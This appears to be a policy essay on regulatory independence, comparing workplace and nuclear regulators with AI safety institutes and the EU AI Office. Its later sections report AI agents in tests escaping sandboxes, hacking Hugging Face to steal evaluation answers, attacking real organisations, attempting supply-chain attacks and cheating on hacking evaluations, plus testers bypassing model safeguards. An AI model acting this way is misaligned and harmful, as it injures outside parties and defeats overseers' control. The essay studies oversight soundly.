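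Concerns about the bill extended beyond workers and their unions. BusinessNZ, in *Health and safety reforms put the focus where it belongs* (2026), welcomed less paperwork for small, low-risk firms and denied that the law lowers standards. Business Canterbury (2026) wanted an "education first" regulator. The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management, which represents safety managers, predicted more harm and more red tape in *Time to scrap the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* (2026), and said an employers' association had also raised concerns. Sonya Rockhouse and Anna Osborne, who lost family members at Pike River, joined the trade unions in sponsoring a petition against the bill. The unions' federation, NZCTU (2026), credits the petition with delaying the law until after the November election and wants the next government to repeal it.

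That election produced no clear winner. *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by the end of November the National Party, which led the outgoing coalition, was negotiating with the small centrist Opportunity Party. *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (Oliver, 2026) said a new government was unlikely before the new year. The law could therefore change again before it takes effect.

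Businesses asked for the reform and got much of it, but that alone does not make it capture. They asked openly, the coalition agreement between two of the governing parties promised it, and opponents could campaign against it. The reform does show the limits of separation. WorkSafe had its own board and no duty to promote an industry, but a minister could still change its priorities through its budget, her instructions and the law.

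### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new mission

American nuclear regulation has moved in the same direction. In 2024, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. The Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to add efficiency to its mission and not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a mission statement that refers to protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

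President Trump went further in an executive order of 23 May 2025, criticising the NRC for guarding against remote risks without considering the downsides of not building reactors. The order set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. It required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and reconsider its assumption that even a very small dose of radiation carries some risk. The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a reason, although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In December the NRC's staff finished the safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming well ahead of the original schedule.

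The Act tells the regulator not to restrict nuclear technology needlessly, which still lets it refuse an unsafe reactor because that restriction is necessary. The American drug regulator also weighs a medicine's benefits to patients without having to help its manufacturer grow. The order's target for nuclear capacity is closer to promotion, because each refusal makes the target harder to reach. The 18-month limit may also cause trouble, as the drug regulator's deadlines seem to have done. The dismissal matters because commissioners who can lose their jobs at any time may avoid an unwelcome decision, even if their legal duties have not changed.

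### The harm in saying no

The case for these changes is that a safety regulator can kill people by blocking something useful, and that nobody will blame it for those deaths. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from coal-fired power in Europe caused about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, and gas about 3. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces coal, one year's delay costs

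8 × 25 = 200 lives.

Suppose the regulator spends that year on a check that makes an accident that would kill 10,000 people less likely. The check prevents more deaths than the delay causes only if it lowers the chance of the accident over the reactor's life by more than 2 percentage points, which would be a very large improvement for a modern reactor. If the reactor replaces gas, the delay causes about 24 deaths, and the check needs to lower the chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If it replaces wind power, the delay may cause almost no deaths. A regulator that looks only at the reactor cannot tell whether the check prevents more deaths than the delay causes.

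This argument is sound, but it does not show that the NRC was the main obstacle to nuclear power in the United States. In 2012 the NRC approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They began operating about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, mostly because of construction problems. In January 2023 the NRC certified NuScale's small reactor design, but the first project to use it collapsed that November because the expected price of its electricity had risen. Strict rules may have added to the costs in both cases, but faster approval would not have solved either project's other problems.

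A lenient regulator can also block a technology by allowing an accident that turns the public against it. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised the price of electricity. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people in 21 Japanese cities then used less heating in cold weather, and that at least 1,280 of them died as a result between 2011 and 2014. Those deaths are a reason not to keep safe reactors closed, but the regulator that left Fukushima Daiichi unprepared is also partly responsible for them, because Japan would not have closed the other reactors without the accident.

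## How AI safety institutes depend on the companies they test

An AI safety institute needs a developer's consent even to examine an unreleased model, and in Britain and the United States the developer can legally refuse. By contrast, Japan's nuclear regulator could have closed Fukushima Daiichi without its owner's consent.

Governments can also interfere with an institute's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold their new models from British testers. A law that stops companies from refusing access may not help an institute that loses access because a government objects.

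### How an evaluation is arranged

A pre-deployment evaluation starts when a developer has nearly finished a model. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The institute can ask for such a model, but relies on the developer to tell it when one is ready.

Institutes and companies usually set out their terms in a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions that either side can normally abandon without penalty. The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It would get access to their major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the institute, now called CAISI, has since renegotiated both agreements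 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The developer then supplies the model, often in a version that the public never gets. Commercial models come with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If a filter blocks a question about how to make a nerve agent, testers learn that the filter works on that question, but not what the model is capable of or what a criminal would get by bypassing the filter. Developers therefore frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Only the developer can provide such a version of a closed model, which runs on the developer's own computers. An institute thus still needs the company's help after release, when anyone can buy the ordinary version.

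Testers question the model, give it tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and try to defeat its safeguards. They rarely have as much time as they want. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, an article by the Center for AI Policy, an American campaign group, noted that limited time and resources had hampered an early evaluation of an Anthropic model, and that users would probably find more ways around the safeguards. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 envisaged a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

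A short test is more likely to miss a danger than to find one that doesn't exist. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study showing that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. If a model fails to break into a simulated network within a week, the testers know only that it failed with that much time and computing power, whereas a single success would show that it can. A company that gives testers little time is therefore more likely to get a reassuring result, even if it doesn't intend to.

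The developer usually hears about faults before the public does, because it has to fix them. In the United States, officials from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST said the agreements supported information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". It did not mention in its announcement a minimum testing period, a right to publish the results or a duty on the company to act on them. Even a company that cannot veto a report has some influence over it, since it can withhold its next model.

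The public often learns the test results after a model's release. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released it. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September 2026 and published a critical report on 28 September. Some delay is sensible, because describing an unrepaired fault would help attackers. But both reports came out too late for outsiders to use them to argue against release.

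### What happens when a model looks dangerous

Neither institute can block a release. If staff find a problem, they can tell the developer, which may fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. They can also tell ministers, who then need some other legal power to intervene or have to persuade the company.

The American government used both methods in June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the department had been concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next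 model release* (Gold). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

A developer that can legally refuse a test may still find it hard to refuse the White House. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they gave officials a quick way to keep a model from foreigners but no published standard for deciding when it was safe enough to release. Under the June order, the voluntary process was not supposed to become a "licensing regime". That month, OpenAI's executives said the process did not exist yet, although the government was already influencing who could use their model.

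By July, the government also had to approve the lists of partners allowed to use the two companies' most restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

The US government completed its testing framework at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers the ability of advanced models to carry out cyberattacks and that developers may decline to take part. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that it applies only to closed models, and that it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details or how it would enforce them. If the details are not published, the public cannot tell how high a standard a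 model had to meet to pass, and a company that doesn't know them cannot prepare for the test.

### The American centre and the industry

When Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would serve as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

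Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The statement supports both readings, since CAISI would still test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, but would also defend American companies against foreign rules and work for American dominance of international standards.

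A model that could help both hackers and weapon makers concerns the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and without a single point of contact, a company might have to arrange a separate test with each. But CAISI can serve as that contact only if companies keep coming to it, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A point of contact need not be lenient, and the statement did not tell CAISI to measure companies' satisfaction, as New Zealand's Department of Labour did with its customers.

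In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. All five leading American developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The day before the agreements, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering compulsory reviews. Ayres and Braithwaite might have expected companies to volunteer when compulsion seemed possible. But negotiations may have started well before those reports, and the companies had other reasons to sign.

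AI companies cooperate partly because the tests are useful to them. CAISI's staff can draw on secret intelligence about foreign hackers, which a company cannot get from a private tester, and the new agreements allow tests in classified settings. A good relationship with a federal tester may also help a company argue against other rules. In 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers that worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. ABC News reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that only wanted weak oversight would be unlikely to ask for a stronger tester, unless it expected the tester to take the place of a regulator.

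### A centre with few defences against the White House

CAISI had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. Congress has never given it a permanent basis in law, although some members have drafted bills to do so. An administration can therefore rename it, give it new duties or close it without a vote in Congress.

In April 2026 CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost his job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the agency that houses the centre, has since also acted as its director.

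The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

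Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a centre with more staff could then test models more thoroughly while the public learned less about the results.

The new reporting arrangement probably did not end the public reports, because they had stopped by August and the arrangement was still recent in November. The centre may have published less because more of its work was secret, or because it had no settled director to approve reports. Companies may have objected, or the White House may have intervened earlier than the former officials knew. Nobody has published evidence that shows which explanation is correct. A right to publish in the agreements would help if companies had objected, but it would do little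 if the White House was responsible, because the staff would still answer to the White House.

Before the reports stopped, the centre's public work included assessments of Chinese models. A joint assessment with AISI, published in July 2026, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was less capable of carrying out cyberattacks than the leading American models. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the centre can test them without permission and criticise them without losing access to later ones. Readers who saw only such reports would learn more about the risks of foreign models than about those of the American models that far more Americans use.

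### Britain's institute and its ministry

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model either, and it too is part of a government that wants the industry to grow. Jones describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In January 2025 that department published a plan to attract AI companies and build more data centres. The next month the department signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July it signed another with OpenAI, which covered possible investment in Britain and the exchange of technical information with AISI.

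A minister who receives a worrying test result may therefore be negotiating an investment with the company whose model was tested. Britain's Department of Energy was in a similar position before the Piper Alpha fire, although it could prosecute an oil company, and did. AISI's scientists have no such power, and if the minister doesn't act on their findings, they can only publish them.

Public funding gives AISI some protection. The American thrift regulator depended on fees from the banks it oversaw, but AISI's income doesn't fall when a company stops cooperating. AISI does lose information, and perhaps some of its reputation as the first place companies send new models.

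Research partnerships bring AISI closer to the companies it tests. AISI extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began one with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. It has studied voice systems with the company ElevenLabs. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that corrupting a model's training data may be easier than researchers had thought. AISI has also tested the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own AI agents, which an outsider can do only if the developer invites it.

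Much of this research requires working closely with the companies. But a scientist who hopes to write her next paper with a company, or needs its help with an experiment, has a personal reason to avoid a quarrel with it. Kwak called this sort of influence cultural capture. No one has documented a case in which AISI softened a result for a research partner, but such a case would be hard for outsiders to detect because early drafts of AISI's reports are not public.

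### People who move between institutes and companies

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned while building such models. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, including Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

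Collin Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI before he became CAISI's director. Tom's Hardware reported that he gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. The company had refused to loosen its safeguards for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk.

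A former employee may favour his old company, and giving up shares doesn't end old friendships. But a general concern about conflicts of interest would probably have led to a rule for former employees of every developer. Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the centre had agreements with both at the time, but the reported objection was to his links with the one that had fallen out with the government.

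Makkai and Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing homes gives reason not to predict inspectors' behaviour from their careers. Irving, for example, came from the industry and criticises it. After leaving AISI, he said the leading companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). He was free to speak by then, so his remark is little evidence of what serving staff feel able to publish.

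*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has attracted skilled people although it pays less than private companies. People who take a pay cut to join probably care about the work, but better-paid jobs remain open to them, mostly at the companies whose models they test or at firms that do business with those companies.

### Faults found, and reports published

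The institutes have nevertheless found serious faults, and developers have fixed some of them. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. They also note that other countries' institutes and independent testers use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Testers who use it do not have to build their own tools or borrow a developer's. In February 2026 AISI announced grants for 60 research projects on making AI systems behave as intended, under a £27 million programme.

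AISI also publishes results that companies probably do not welcome. In 2026 it published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Testers gave the model a cybersecurity task in a simulation and watched whether it attacked targets outside the task. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of their hacking ability.

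These reports are good evidence that voluntary access does not always keep an institute silent, but they do not show how complete the published record is. At one stage AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of named models. It had also tested 22 anonymous models, and testers got past the safeguards on all of them, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. AISI has since published several more reports on named models.

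Anonymous test results show a government that safeguards are weak across the industry, and companies may be more willing to take part if nobody can rank them. But a hospital choosing between two models cannot use such results, and a company with unusually poor safeguards avoids embarrassment. AISI could name a model when its developer has had time to fix a fault but has not, and leave out names in surveys of the whole industry.

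NIST referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the improvements that followed joint testing by CAISI and AISI. Companies have more reason to describe the faults they fixed than the ones they left alone. Norway's auditors checked what became of each fault offshore, but nobody outside the institutes and the companies can do the same here unless someone publishes a list of the faults, including those still open.

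### When the evaluator created the danger

In July 2026 AISI itself put outsiders at risk when it tested the hacking ability of AI agents with access to the open internet and without the filters that normally block attacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into software that the public uses, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's investigation found no evidence of harm.

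Security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. In its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system for watching such a test while it ran. AISI promised live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and said it would ask METR, an independent research group that tests AI models, to review the incident.

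The AI Security Institute (AISI) was unusually frank in its disclosure, and far more open than Pike River Coal had been about its methane ignitions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 improper actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI named both models and said that its own choices had partly enabled the actions. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

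Still, AISI decided for itself how to investigate, what to change and whom to invite as a reviewer. Developers let it switch off their filters because they trust it as a testing partner, which gives it a strong reason to run its tests safely. The strangers the agents approached had no such relationship with AISI, had not agreed to take part in a test and could not withdraw from it.

### The models that Britain did not receive

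Companies were slow at first to give AISI access to their models. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but in April Politico reported that several developers had not yet given Britain the early access they had promised. Access then improved, and for a time AISI tested many of the leading models before their public release.

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to AISI. According to Jones, the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested.

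On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

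There is a reasonable case for that order of events. A model that can find unknown faults in software endangers every network that has those faults, and each additional tester adds a place where someone could steal or misuse it. AISI's own incident, two months earlier, had shown that even a careful tester can lose control of an agent. But the British had long experience of such tests and had done some of them with the Americans. Testing in both countries at once would also have given each a chance to catch what the other missed.

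The official's remark about every new model seems to conflict with the test of GPT-6 Astra, unless the American review of that model had finished in time for AISI to test it too. Outsiders could not check this because the White House had not published the policy.

It took 17 days to restore access. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and Butcher attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI. American developers did not have to give AISI early access, but they could now do so without annoying their government, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

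Seventeen days is a long time given how quickly companies now release models. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Politico's report suggested that the request covered these models. If AISI had not tested a model before its launch, restoring access afterwards could not make a pre-deployment evaluation possible.

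An institute without early access can still buy access to a released model like any other customer, though not to the version with its filters removed. It can also study open-weight models. In 2026 AISI found that the best of these were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gives a rough idea of how far behind a tester would fall if it relied on open-weight models alone. Neither method would have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic never put it on general sale.

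AISI embarrassed Anthropic in August with its account of Mythos 5, and Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model in September. There is no evidence that this was retaliation. Anthropic publicly said that it was coordinating access with the American government, and that government's wish to test first is enough to explain what happened. The affair therefore does not prove that companies control their testers, but it does expose a weakness of voluntary access. Because a company need not give a reason for holding a model back, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is obeying its government or punishing a critic.

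Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on privileged access, and they want it to do more work that does not depend on early access to models, such as supporting British testing firms. Parliament could instead require developers to submit their models. That would be enough to get models from a company that simply preferred not to share them. But an American company that had promised the White House it would wait, or that had received an export control order, would have to disobey one of the two governments.

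## AI regulators with legal powers

The European AI Office can order a developer to hand over a model, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can only ask for it. California and New York have also passed laws on the most advanced models, with financial penalties for violations.

### What the European AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope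 of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, acting through the AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now require information from a provider, demand access to a model for testing, order the provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

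The right of access removes several weaknesses of voluntary testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission set the deadline and ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. That may include the source code and the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how it behaves. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. Before it appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has recently had a contract with any provider. A lawyer told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers is itself punishable.

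The Commission's rules let it keep a model off the European market and, in an emergency, block one temporarily before it opens a case. Barry Scannell, another technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the market and that fines are its strongest power. He is wrong on the first point but partly right about enforcement. If a company ignored an order blocking its model, the Commission's main recourse would be a fine, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

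### A code written with the companies

The Act's duties are broad, so a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments contributed, according to the European Commission.

The European Commission also invited model providers, which it called the code's "main addressees", to separate workshops with the lead drafters. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, studied lobbying papers and interviewed people involved, and concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules, Euronews (2025) reported. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that a few leading American companies got privileged access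 near the end of the drafting. Industry groups, however, found the code too restrictive. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

Separate technical meetings with companies are defensible, because the companies know which tests are practical. But the meetings exclude the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted present when a regulator bargains with a firm. Still, critics cannot prove capture by pointing to privileged access unless they can also name a needed safeguard that the drafters dropped because companies objected.

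The Commission had its own reason to please the companies. Signing the code was voluntary, and a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* argued that the Commission, as the future regulator, needed signatures as a political success. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta does not appear on the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

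### The cooperative first year

The European Commission promised that if a signatory did not carry out all its commitments immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith, help it to comply and "not reproach" it for violating the Act. Fines would begin in August 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, officials had first proposed this grace period in private meetings with the providers and admitted it after press reports.

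The AI Office conceded little by making the promise, because it could not have fined anyone that year and the promise had a fixed end date. The private offer is harder to defend, because people outside the meetings did not know about the concession and so could not object to it.

For that year, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), so there was no panel to raise an alert for ten of the twelve months. The EU also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Next Web reported that the company agreed in June, shortly before access became compulsory. The approaching deadline may have influenced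 Anthropic, but nobody has shown that it did.

The AI Office played down the change when its legal powers took effect. According to the European Commission, the office described its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice" and told them that in one important way "nothing changes in August". It added that it might use its powers where dialogue was not enough.

### The first test of enforcement

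The AI Office's first test arose from incidents disclosed shortly before it gained its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to the evaluation they were taking, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Benifei complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog".

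On 31 July the Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It then sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, MLex reported in early September. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said this round did not cover every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Leaving those providers out saves effort if the dialogue produced the same information, but what a company says in conversation may be harder to use against it later than a formal answer.

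OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. They had not opened by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

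The Commission has therefore moved up the enforcement pyramid from talks to compulsory questions, roughly as responsive regulation recommends. A developer that gave AISI inadequate documents would not face compulsory questions. But the Commission has moved slowly for this technology. MLex reported that around the start of September, while officials were still gathering information, a further incident came to light in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

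### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. If the agents that escaped were unreleased models under test, a plain reading suggests the Act did not yet cover them.

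Legislators wanted the exemption to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text. Without the exemption, a laboratory might need to satisfy a regulator before trying out each new idea.

The Commission has at least three possible replies:

- The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks Hugging Face is no longer confined to a laboratory. The difficulty is that OpenAI did not intend a real-world test.
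- A company that uses a model internally may thereby have placed it on the market. The Commission told MLex that this might be true of the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it would assess each incident separately.
- The incidents could show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research, as people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg.

The second reply is stronger if staff were already using the model for ordinary work than if they were only testing it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's models had been released. MLex called them unreleased, but The Next Web identified one as Sol, the company's flagship. If a model was already on sale in Europe, its developer could not easily argue that the test came before its release.

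Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks a case-by-case approach leaves too much uncertainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to be broad, because a model can be dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. The Commission's interpretation does not bind the companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. If the court sided with the companies, even a strict and well-staffed AI Office would lack the legal power to punish what happened in July.

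### Forty people in a department that promotes AI

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. AISI, which cannot compel anyone, has more than a hundred technical staff. In May 2026, five members of parliament from different parties warned that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Commission added 38 people as enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

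If forty people had to read replies from thirty companies, each company would have little more than one person assigned to it, and that person would also have to test models. The Office can appoint outside experts, but it needs staff who understand their findings well enough to defend them against a company's lawyers.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, also has something like a dual mandate. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) tasks it with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, along with Europe's competitiveness and growth. One of the office's six units deals with safety and one with regulation and compliance, while others cover areas such as innovation and robotics, according to the European Commission's *European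 AI Office*.

The AI Office differs from the old oil and nuclear regulators in one respect. It promotes European industry, but most of the leading developers it polices are American. Its promotional role could therefore make it lenient towards Mistral, a French developer, and strict towards OpenAI. That role could also make the Office cautious with both, because European businesses build products on American models and would suffer if a company withdrew one.

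Pressure from Washington may influence the Commission more than sympathy with the companies it oversees. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. If the Commission now hesitates to open a case against two American companies, fear of a trade war would explain it at least as well as sympathy would. Outsiders also couldn't tell either motive from doubts about the research exemption.

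### California and New York

California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the European law does.

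New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | European Union | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for a report | Depends on the incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
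| Who can punish | European Commission | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials demand a model to test? | Yes | No | No |

A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Californian penalty deters companies mainly through embarrassment and whatever else a court case might reveal.

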